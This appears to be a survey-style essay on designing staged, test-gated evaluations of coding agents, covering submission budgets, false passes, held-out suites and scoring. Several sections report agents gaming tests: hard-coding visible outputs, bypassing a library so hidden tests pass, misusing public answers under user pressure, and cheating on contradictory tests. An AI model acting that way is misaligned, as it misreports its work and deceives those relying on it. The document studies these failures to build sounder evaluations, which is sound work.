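The table shows average scores for the three tasks on which the specialist model beats the agent's own language model. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist.

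| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, flagged runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that excluding the flagged runs barely changes the results. That is clearly true for Qwen-122B, but for Step-3.7-Flash the exclusion removes almost half of a small gain. The flagging rule may also miss some hill-climbing, because an agent that reruns its code between calls can still be adjusting the code to match the correct answers.

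The tool also raised the average cost of a run on these three tasks by 46% for Qwen-122B and 40% for Step-3.7-Flash, and the average time by 31% and 23%. Across the models and tasks, only 8% to 22% of runs called the tool five times or more, and 4% to 49% never called it.

### How generous the budget should be

Developers rerun their tests all day without penalty, so it seems odd to penalise an agent for doing the same. A tight cap on submissions also makes the result depend on how well the agent rations them, so a cautious agent may beat one that programs better.

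*WILDROADBENCH* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set a tight cap on submissions. Agents had five hours to build a program that finds road damage in drone photographs, and could submit it up to five times for testing on 1,061 hidden images. Each submission returned a single score, and the best score counted. Of the 15 runs on the leaderboard, nine used all five submissions and ended with more than an hour left.

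One DeepSeek Reasoner run scored 0.0006 on each of its first four submissions and 0.1002 on its fifth, which put it in fifth place. With the same submissions but a cap of four, it would have come last. Three of the nine runs, including this one, got their best score on the fifth submission, so a sixth might have raised their scores.

The cap also didn't reliably make agents careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all five submissions within 16 minutes, and the first three received the same score. Four of the nine runs scored zero on their first submission. If any of those zeros came from a program that didn't run properly or wrote its output in the wrong format, a check that didn't count toward the cap, like Marmoset's public tests, would have saved the agent one of its five submissions.

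*EdgeBench* shows how much an agent can gain from more submissions. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The first 11 submissions contributed 4.5 points of that gain. An agent limited to 11 submissions would probably have used them more sparingly, but it would have had far fewer chances to find out which parts of its analysis were wrong.

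Zhu and colleagues also tested whether long runs do better simply because they allow more lucky tries. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 worked either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best separate attempts 36.1, so the agent benefited from building on its earlier work and feedback. But the same hidden tests supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some of the difference may come from fitting those tests. Computing the final score on a separate held-out suite would have shown how much of the difference came from this.

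The comparison with developers supports unlimited testing more than unlimited verdicts. Developers can read the tests they rerun all day. Hidden tests are more like user reports after a release, which arrive slowly, at a stage when mistakes have serious consequences. *EdgeBench* similarly distinguishes quick local checks, which agents can repeat freely, from slower feedback on submitted work. An evaluator can therefore give agents unlimited use of the public and released tests and still limit verdicts on the hidden ones.

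A tight cap on submissions is particularly unfair if the requirements are vague. One of the Maryland instructors noticed that project descriptions no longer needed to cover every detail, because students could use the release tests to check their interpretations. In the date example, the requirements might not specify whether "Sept" is valid, so an agent might have to use up a submission to find out what the evaluator left out.

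If the verdict is only pass or fail, allowing many submissions requires few extra tests. Under the earlier assumptions for one stage, 50 random tests and 12 submissions give a failure rate of at most 10.4%. Keeping that limit with 100 submissions takes 70 tests. The calculation assumes that a program always gets the same result on the same test, so the evaluator has to remove random failures first. More detailed verdicts weaken the limit, so the evaluator should allow far fewer submissions when using them.

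For the date parser, 100 submissions per stage and 70 tests would probably be better than 12 submissions and 50 tests. Agents could then recover from several wrong guesses about the requirements, although more submissions wouldn't have helped the *BackendForge* agent that gave up with calls left. The harness should record the result of every submission so readers can see how far each agent had got after 12. Those results would only approximate the results of a run capped at 12, since an agent told it has 100 submissions has less reason to save them.

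## Submissions that pass without meeting the specification

A false pass is a submission that the gate accepts even though it doesn't meet the requirements, usually because no test covers what it gets wrong. An agent can get a false pass without trying to cheat. A false fail is a correct submission that the gate rejects. The cause may be a test with a wrong expected answer, a test of something that isn't in the requirements, or a random failure.

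### How errors build up over the stages

Suppose the date parser treats 2100 as a leap year, but the program passes stage 1 because none of the 50 numeric tests uses a date in that year. In stage 4, a test converts 11 p.m. on 28 February 2100 in London to the date in Tokyo. The correct answer is 1 March, but the program prints 29 February. The agent has just added time zones, so it will probably look for the fault there, although it is in calendar code that has passed every test since stage 1. If no later test had exposed the fault, the agent would have passed all four stages with it still in place.

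Resubmission makes false passes more common. Suppose submissions are independent, and each has a 20% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being faulty but passing, and a 75% chance of failing. With one submission per stage, 5% of runs pass a given stage with a faulty program. Allowing up to 12 submissions raises that to 19%. In both cases, one pass in five is false, so a run that clears four such stages has a 59% chance of including at least one false pass. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a modest error rate at each gate can make the final result unreliable.

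The damage from a false fail depends on its cause. After a random failure, the agent can resubmit the same work. But a test with a wrong expected answer rejects every correct program and passes only programs that give the same wrong answer.

### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a good test result can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines long, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has about 59 visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time, and about 93 held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements,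 and the reference solution passes both sets.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their held-out results varied widely and were worse for weaker models. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled each feature in a separate piece of code that didn't share information with the others, so it couldn't group rows by a column from a joined table.

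The largest gaps were on the largest tasks. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The relationship is loose, since some small tasks also have features that interact in difficult ways. There is still reason to expect the same trend within a staged run, because the program grows at every stage and each new feature can interact with all the earlier ones.

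Choosing versions by their visible score can widen the gap between visible and held-out results. In one run, an agent wrote a working C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the search replaced it with a version that had stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate shortcuts were rare. Features that failed when combined accounted for far more of the gap, and giving agents more search steps didn't reliably close it.

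### When the tests cannot see a requirement

The agents in SpecBench could read the visible tests, but hidden tests can also produce false passes, as Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found in *Building to the Test*. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. A suite of 222 hidden tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The tests operated the table through a demonstration program written by the agent, so they could pass whether that program used the library or had its own copy of the code.

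In 6 of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them while working and see each test's name and result, but not its content. Half of those 12 runs also included a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. The researchers then checked whether the demonstration program used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

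| Model | Access to the hidden tests | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
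| GPT-5.5 | yes, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them.

Eight runs passed all 222 tests, so a gate that requires every test to pass would have accepted them. In four of the eight, at least one function worked only because the demonstration program had its own version of it, which makes those runs false passes for a customer who wanted a reusable library. In one of these four, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a run where the demonstration program did use the library.

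The agents without test access had the opposite problem, delivering real libraries with many behaviours missing. Three runs per condition are too few to say how common either problem is, but the study shows that a detailed, accurate test suite can miss the main thing the customer asked for. An evaluator could supply the demonstration program instead of leaving it to the agent, but the requirements would then have to specify the library's interface. Ma and colleagues had to write a separate connecting program for each of the six libraries built without test access, because each agent had chosen its own design.

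### Repeated demands for a better result

Every rejection in a staged protocol is in effect a request for another attempt. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examined how such requests affect an agent that can also read the answers. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks, each with a public evaluation set whose answers are in the agent's workspace and a private set that the agent never sees. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one.

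In a pilot with two models, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public set, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. Some gaps in the benchmark itself were much larger. One Claude Opus 4.6 run scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private set in a task that involved locating handwritten characters. But an agent that used the public answers could still produce a good program, as in a Claude Sonnet 4.6 run on a text task that scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.97 on the private set.

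A language model that reviewed the agents' code found misuse of the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, according to the paper's main results (its conclusion gives 462). In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per setting, pressure affected when misuse began. The average first misuse came in round 20 under gentle encouragement, round 4 under insistent demands, and round 12 under abusive messages. An explicit ban on using the public answers reduced the share of runs with misuse from 100% to 8.3% (one run in 12).

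These agents could see the answers, so the study can't show how agents respond to pressure when their only feedback is "fail". The study is more relevant to the tests that a staged protocol releases. An agent that can read its regression tests could pass them without preserving the general behaviour they were written to protect.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written requirements, and told agents to follow the requirements. Any pass was therefore a false pass. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests.

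Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. The second increase is larger, but contradictory tests should be much rarer than sound ones. If 5 tasks in 100 had such tests, the extra submissions would add about three genuine passes and a quarter of a false one. Resubmission would still be worth allowing if the evaluator checks the tests carefully enough to keep contradictions rare.

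Agents also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a run by reporting that the task needed human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different for newer models.

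A staged protocol could similarly let an agent report a test it suspects is faulty, and someone would check the test before the run continued. To discourage reports after every failure, the harness could return the lost submission only when the report proves correct. Reporting is less useful when the agent sees only a pass/fail verdict, because it can't tell a faulty test from a fault in its own program.

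### Combining features before the end and at the end

One safeguard is to test earlier features together at later stages. The time-zone stage of the date parser could include a test for "next Friday" in Tokyo when it is still Thursday in London, which requires the relative-date code and the time-zone code to work together. If the two don't work together, the agent finds out while it can still repair the program.

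Zhao and colleagues tried adding such combined tests to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that combined tests help an agent that could build the feature but had no reason to, and do little for one that finds the combination too difficult. The gap is an imperfect measure of success because it can shrink either when the agent does better on the held-out tests or when it does worse on the visible ones.

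A final held-out suite can check combinations that no gate covered. Agents see no results from it during the run, so they can't adapt to it. It detects false passes too late to prevent them, but the evaluator can still use it to trace where they arose. After the run, the harness can apply the relevant part of the suite to the copy of the program it saved at each pass. If the copy from stage 1 fails on 29 February 2100, that would show that the first gate wrongly passed the program, even if the agent repaired it later.

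What held-out tests can detect depends on how they differ from the visible ones. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) converts 1,000 research papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. The average task has 16 visible measurements, which the agent can use freely, and 16 hidden ones. The hidden measurements can detect an agent that has fitted its method to the visible ones. But if both sets check the same features in the same way, they will probably miss features that fail only in combination, a kind of failure that SpecBench's held-out tests did catch.

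The leaderboards in that study average the visible and hidden results, so an agent can still raise its score by tuning to the visible tests. A final suite is more informative if the evaluator reports its result separately.

The harness also has to stop accepting changes before the final check. When the run ends, it should copy the program and rebuild it from source in a clean environment. If an agent can submit again after seeing the final result, the final test suite has become another gate, and the evaluator needs new tests for the final check.

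### Searching for failures that the tests missed

A fixed test suite covers only the cases its author thought of. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for new cases. Agents must move 20 software projects to a different technology, for example from C to Rust, while keeping their behaviour the same. An untouched project would pass every behavioural test, so the benchmark uses three gates in a row.

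A language model first compares the old and new source code and decides whether the agent has really replaced the old technology. The harness then runs the fixed tests, more than 6,000 per task on average, and requires all of them to pass. Finally, six other agents get one hour each to find a difference in behaviour. These agents can reject the work only with a test that passes on the original and fails three times in a row on the new version. The harness applies all three gates after the run ends, so the agent being evaluated never receives a verdict.

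| Where the run ended | Runs, of 520 |
|---|---|
| No real migration, and some fixed tests failed | 150 |
| No real migration, but every fixed test passed | 30 |
| Real migration, but some fixed tests failed | 252 |
| Real migration and every fixed test passed, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three gates | 28 |

If the fixed tests had been the only check, 118 runs would have passed. Thirty of them had not done the migration, and the verifiers found faults in 60 of the other 88, typically within 17 minutes. In one case, the original program accepted a comma before the fractional seconds in a timestamp, but the new version treated that timestamp as ordinary text. Whoever wrote the fixed tests had not thought to check for this.

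The verifiers need a reliable reference. In a migration, the original program defines correct behaviour, including its oddities. A reference solution for the date parser might have oddities that the requirements don't mention, so an evaluator would have to check each counterexample against the requirements before rejecting the work. Verification would also take six agent-hours per submission, which is a lot to repeat at every gate. It seems more practical to use verifiers once at the end, or only on submissions that have already passed a stage's tests. Even then, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the program is correct.

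Hong and colleagues also checked the model that served as their first gate against two software researchers, who independently judged 156 runs. The model rejected 14 of the 89 migrations that the researchers considered real and accepted 2 of the 67 that they didn't. If the researchers were right, the false-fail rate was about 16% and the false-pass rate was 3%. The false fails had little effect on the benchmark's results, because 12 of the 14 runs would have failed the fixed tests anyway. In a staged protocol with a hard gate, the same errors would have kept 14 agents from continuing.

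### Auditing the tests themselves

The evaluator can also search for gaps in the tests before using them on any agent. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, did this for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site that judges submissions with hidden tests. Coding agents wrote new tests from the problem statement and one correct solution, without seeing the official tests or the submissions under audit. The researchers then ran the new tests on 20,375 submissions AtCoder had accepted.

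One agent's tests exposed 589 of the passing submissions (2.9%) as faulty, and five agents together exposed at least 906 (4.4%). The true number of false passes is at least that high, because the audit counts only detected faults. These were contest problems, and the test suites for new agent tasks may well have received less scrutiny.

The auditors also made mistakes. The agent that found the 589 faulty programs initially produced 729 repeatable disagreements. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 because the supposedly correct answer was doubtful or wrong, and 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 submissions that failed only on inputs that the problem statement rules out. An evaluator who added such tests to a gate without checking them would have failed some correct programs.

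The old tests should stay in use alongside the new ones. On a separate set of submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 faulty programs that the same agent's tests missed. For a staged protocol, the audit should come before the first run, so that every agent faces the same gates. It could also help to have an agent that took no part in building a task check the finished version, as Lu and colleagues do. Their earlier cross-checks sent the work back at least once for 37% of the tasks.

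### Keeping the answers away from the agent's code

Even a good test can mislead if the agent's program can interfere with it, and in many benchmarks the program runs alongside the code that decides the result. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes SplitBench, which keeps the program separate from that code. The agent works in one environment, and the harness copies its work to a fresh one for testing. A separate grader holds the expected answers, sends inputs to the test environment and judges the outputs.

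For the date parser, the grader would send "7 Sept 2026", receive the program's output, and compare it with 2026-09-07. The program would never have access to the stored answer or the comparison code. Even if it took over the whole test environment, it would still have to produce the right date.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to SplitBench, which uses a separate grader. The new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts. The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks, with access to the grading code but not to the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. Separating the grader therefore makes the verdict more trustworthy, but the tests still have to check what the specification requires.

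The separation is also less useful when the harness releases tests, because an agent could hard-code the released answers into its program. The current stage's hidden tests remain protected.

### Whether releasing tests helps

Releasing tests after a submission passes can't correct a mistaken pass, because the program has already succeeded on all of those tests. It might help indirectly, since an agent could notice that none of the numeric tests uses a date in 2100 and check that case itself. But the agent could equally conclude that the evaluator doesn't test unusual years and ignore them.

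Letting the agent read old tests also helps it avoid regressions. This affects failed submissions more than false passes, because the harness rejects a program that breaks an old test whether or not the agent has read that test.

Releasing the tests after each stage may make some later passes less reliable. The agent could prepare for the kinds of cases the author tends to test and neglect others that the requirements cover. It could also change old code in ways that satisfy the released tests but fail on similar inputs. New hidden tests at each stage limit simple copying, but they mostly check new features. Releasing the tests therefore seems more likely to move false passes from the current stage's features to older ones than to remove them.

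An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden. The harness could release 40 of a stage's 50 tests and keep the other 10 as hidden regression tests, or it could generate new dates of the same kinds for each later submission. Agents would still get examples to work with, and the harness would still check old features with tests that the agents haven't read.

None of the studies described here measured how releasing tests after a pass affects false passes. Cuadron and Gupta measured success on the next request, and the combined tests in SpecBench were visible from the start. Ma and colleagues suggest comparing other kinds of feedback, such as counts only, a limited number of checks, or a verdict only at the end, but have not tested them.

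An experiment could directly test whether releasing tests to agents after they pass them reduces false passes or only shifts the faults to older features. Three groups of agents would attempt the same staged tasks. One group would never see the tests it had passed, another would receive all of them, and the third would receive most of them. After each run, the evaluator would apply a large held-out suite to the copy saved at every pass and record whether each failure involved a new feature or an old one. If release reduces false passes, the share of saved copies with faults should fall. If it only shifts the faults, that share should stay about the same, but more of the faults should appear in older features.

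## Scoring runs that stop part-way

Under a hard gate, many runs end before the last stage, and the evaluator has to score them. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of the date parser's four gates, counting all its submissions at that gate. Out of 100 runs, about 80 pass stage 1, 64 pass stage 2, 51 pass stage 3 and 41 pass all four. The average run passes 2.36 stages, and only the 51 runs that reach stage 4 provide evidence about it.

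### Five possible scores

| Score | How to calculate it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Stages passed | average number of gates passed per run | 2.36 of 4 |
| Full completion | share of runs that pass the last gate | 41% |
| Pass rate at a stage | runs that pass the stage, divided by runs that reach it | 80% at every stage |
| Weighted points | points for each stage passed, here 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 52.5 of 100 |
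| Passes per submission | all stages passed, divided by all submissions | 0.80 with one submission per stage |

The choice of score can change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent always passes exactly two stages, while another passes all four in 40% of its runs and none in the rest. The first agent wins on average stages passed, by 2.0 to 1.6. The second wins on completion, by 40% to 0%, and on weighted points, by 40 to 30.

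*EvoCode-Bench* shows a similar reversal. Shen and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every task and credited a round if any attempt passed it. GLM-5.1 earned more of the credit than Kimi K2.6 (36.2% against 31.9%) but finished fewer of the 26 tasks (four against six, or 15.4% against 23.1%). With a gap of only two tasks, the reversal may be due to chance.

Passes per submission is the easiest of the five to misuse. An agent that passes stage 1 on its first try and then quits scores 1.0, and one that clears all four stages in 12 submissions scores 0.33. The ratio is useful mainly for comparing agents that got equally far. The evaluator should also divide total passes by total submissions instead of averaging each run's ratio. In the example, averaging would give 0.65 instead of 0.80, because a run that fails its only submission would count as much as one that passes four.

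### Why later stages can look easier

In the first example every task was equally hard. Now suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of passing each gate, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Within each task, all stages are equally hard.

| Stage | Runs that reach it, of 1,000 | Of these, on hard tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 725 | 250 | 79.5% |
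| 3 | 576 | 125 | 85.2% |
| 4 | 491 | 63 | 89.3% |

The pass rate rises because most runs on hard tasks have stopped by stage 4. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that time zones are easier than numeric dates, or that the agent improves during a run.

Selection can also make a weaker agent look better than a stronger one. Suppose two agents both have a 95% chance of passing each gate of an easy task, but on hard tasks the stronger agent has an 80% chance at each gate and the weaker one 20%. Among runs that reach stage 4, the stronger agent passes 89% and the weaker one 94%. The weaker agent scores higher because almost all its remaining runs are on easy tasks, while many of the stronger agent's are on hard ones.

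Tasks of different lengths cause a related problem. In *EvoCode-Bench*, the average pass rate rose from 15.8% at round 8 to 17.3% at round 9, even though a run that had failed could not recover. The rise can only come from five tasks ending after round 8 and leaving the average. Seventeen tasks had an eighth round and 12 had a ninth, so with 13 agents the percentages correspond to a fall from 35 successes in 221 runs to 27 in 156.

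Selection also affects which kinds of failure an evaluator sees. Shen and colleagues found that the weakest agents failed mostly because they missed a requirement, while stronger ones also broke old features or left outdated behaviour in place. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the weaker agents stopping before the rounds that change earlier requirements.

### Keeping the stopped runs in view

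The simplest remedy is to print the number of runs next to every pass rate. "89% of 491 runs, from 1,000 that started" is much harder to misread than "89%".

A survival curve shows the share of all starting runs that have passed each stage. In the mixed example, the shares are 72.5%, 57.6%, 49.1% and 43.9%. The curve flattens towards the end, which could still suggest that the later stages are easier, so the evaluator should draw separate curves for easy and hard tasks if it is possible to tell them apart. The evaluator can also compare two agents at a late stage using only the tasks on which both reached it.

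Some runs stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as an outage at the model's provider. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who leave a study early, and the standard answer is the Kaplan–Meier method. It multiplies the pass rates of the runs that the evaluator could observe at each stage:

```
S(k) = (passed_1 / observed_1) × (passed_2 / observed_2) × ... × (passed_k / observed_k)
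```

Suppose 80 of 100 runs pass stage 1, an outage then ends 20 of them, and 48 of the remaining 60 pass stage 2. Counting the outages as failures gives a survival rate of 48% after stage 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. That estimate is fair only if the outages hit runs at random. If difficult tasks take longer, and so are more likely to be interrupted by an outage, it will be too high. A run that reaches the protocol's own time limit should count as a failure, because the limit is part of the test.

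The evaluator can also start some runs at later stages from a reference solution. In the mixed example, this would give a pass rate of 72.5% at every stage, since hard tasks would be as common at stage 4 as at stage 1. Shen and colleagues did this for every round of *EvoCode-Bench*. When agents started from reference code, their pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, with no sign that later rounds were harder. When agents continued from their own code, their pass rate fell from 26.9% at round 3 to 15.8% at round 8, even though they had four attempts instead of one.

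Agents can rank differently when they start from reference code, because they are then extending someone else's work. Claude Opus 4.6 came first when starting from reference code, with 78.9%, but third when starting from its own code, with 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% from reference code and 54.0% from its own. The two scores also weight the tasks differently, since the reference-code score counts every round equally and the own-code score counts every task equally.

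Shen and colleagues also report that, of the rounds agents failed when building on their own code, 57.0% were solvable when starting from reference code. The failed rounds include 2,931 at round 7, but only about 700 recorded runs had passed round 6, so most of those 2,931 must be runs that had already stopped. The 57.0% therefore mainly measures how much later ability a hard gate leaves untested, rather than how often bad earlier code caused a failure. Even at round 1, where both kinds of run start from the same place, 15.0% of the failed rounds were solvable on another try.

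### Three scores for the same checkpoint

Without a gate, every run can attempt every stage, but one early fault may spoil all the later results. To deal with this, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scores the same code in three ways. The benchmark has 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent always continues from its own files and never receives a test result.

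The strict score requires the code to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score requires only the current checkpoint's tests to pass. The core score covers only behaviour that the current specification states or shows in an example, and leaves out the tests of error handling and less obvious cases.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
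| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

GPT 5.5 passed the core tests at 131 checkpoints, but it passed every test at only 29 of them. At 76 it failed some other test of the same checkpoint, and at the remaining 26 it failed only tests from earlier checkpoints. So the model failed the current checkpoint's own tests more often than it failed only earlier ones. Failing an earlier test wasn't necessarily a regression, because agents could move on after a failure and so may never have passed that test.

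The ranking of the models also depends on which score is used. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost 15 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on core tests but slightly behind on the strict score. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem, so they would all have scored zero if only fully completed problems counted.

Between the first and last checkpoints, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The core rate was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the first checkpoint and 5.4 times at the last, which implies that the isolated rate fell from about 26% to 7%. Neither rate includes old tests, so they can't explain the decline. Agents may have struggled to extend their own code, or the later checkpoints may have been harder. Starting some runs from reference code could have distinguished between these explanations, but the study didn't include such runs.

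Orlanski and colleagues also measured code quality, which a pass/fail score does not measure. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with many branches, rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid such code reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code did not lead to more passes over the three to eight checkpoints of these problems, though it might still help in longer runs.

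### How many changes an agent survives

*StaminaBench*, by Sobal and colleagues, uses the number of turns passed as its main score. The agent first builds a small web server and then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. After every request, the harness tests the whole server. The run ends when the agent fails a turn and has no retries left. The highest possible score is 101, because building the initial server counts as a turn.

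Without retries, none of the seven open models lasted long. The best average was 6.2 turns, by GLM-5 in a simple agent program called Mini-SWE. With retries and test feedback, models lasted much longer. The following averages are for GLM-5 in another agent program, OpenCode.

| After a failed turn | Average turns passed |
|---|---|
| The run ends | 4.5 |
| Up to two retries, told only that tests failed | 10.7 |
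| Up to two retries, with detailed error messages | 57.0 |

The last two rows allow the same number of retries, so the difference between them comes from the content of the verdict. For Qwen3.5-122B, the corresponding averages were 2.8 and 39.4. The effect is much larger than in the embedded-software study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, where detailed feedback raised the total from 48 passes to 56. The scoring method may explain part of this contrast, because counting turns passed magnifies small differences between reliable agents. If the chance of passing were the same at every turn, an average of 4.5 turns would correspond to an 82% chance per turn, 10.7 to 91%, and 57.0 to about 99%. On a task with only four stages, agents with chances of 82% and 99% would pass an average of 2.5 and 3.9 stages, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 instead of more than 12 to 1.

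A long run therefore separates strong agents that would all score near the top on a short one. Its results also vary widely, since one mistake at turn 3 can end a run that might otherwise have lasted 80 turns. With 20 scenarios, GLM-5's lead over Qwen3.5-122B in OpenCode, 57.0 against 39.4, was not statistically significant.

Some runs ended because of the agent program, not the code. In runs that allowed up to ten retries, the OpenHands program raised an error whenever the agent sent the same message four times in a row, and every later request then failed. This ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios. Nemotron Super shut down its own agent program in 11 of 20 scenarios because the command it used to stop the server was too broad. Both count as failures if the evaluation covers the model and its program together. If it covers only the model, the Nemotron Super shutdowns are still the model's own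 mistake, but the GLM-5 errors are hard to classify because the model repeated itself and the program then made recovery impossible.

### Partial credit in continuous development

A run that breaks one old feature and a run that achieves nothing both fail a strict gate. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, uses a score that distinguishes them. It divides the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones linked by a dependency graph. A milestone opens once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on, while the harness separately tests a copy of the code.

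For each milestone, recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the old tests it broke:

```
recall    = fixed / required
precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the month-name stage has 50 new tests, and the agent's program passes 40 of them but breaks 10 old tests. Recall is 80% and precision is 41/51, or about 80%, so the score is also about 80%. If the program broke 40 old tests instead, precision would fall to 51% and the score to 62%.

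Precision can be low even when most of the old program still works. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 new tests but broke 17 old ones would have a precision of 51%, even though 99.7% of the old tests would still pass.

| Model and agent program | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
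| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro fully solved the largest share of milestones but was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the main score. According to Deng and colleagues, the fully solved milestones were mostly early ones that depended on little else.

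When every milestone instead started from the project's original code, frontier models scored above 80%. The difference was especially large for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% starting from the original code and 21.1% starting from its own. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well score higher, but the FEATUREARC runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and others showed that inherited faults are still a problem.

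As the runs went on, agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate, but their cumulative precision levelled off. *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen's post about the benchmark, projects that Claude Opus 4.6 would level off at a score of about 45% however long it continued. The projection comes from fitting the curve *y* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*)), which assumes a ceiling, *a*. The fit can therefore estimate how high a ceiling would be, but it is only weak evidence that progress would stop there. An agent that spent some time repairing old faults might stop following the curve.

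### What a published result must state

A score means little without the protocol behind it. In *StaminaBench*, GLM-5 averaged 4.5, 10.7 or 57.0 turns in the same agent program, depending on the retries and the verdict. A comparable report for the date parser would contain at least the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Gate rule | every test of the current and earlier stages must succeed, and the next stage stays closed until then |
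| Verdict | "pass" or "fail" only |
| Submission budget | 12 for the whole run, with no other penalty |
| Release | after a pass, the text of the 50 tests just passed and the next requirements |
| Runs per stage | 100 started; 80, 64 and 51 reached stages 2, 3 and 4; 41 finished |
| Repeated attempts | 100 independent runs of one task, all counted |

The report should also name the agent program and its version, because GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns in OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE with the same two retries. It could also give the number of runs that failed the tests, ran out of submissions or time, gave up, or crashed.

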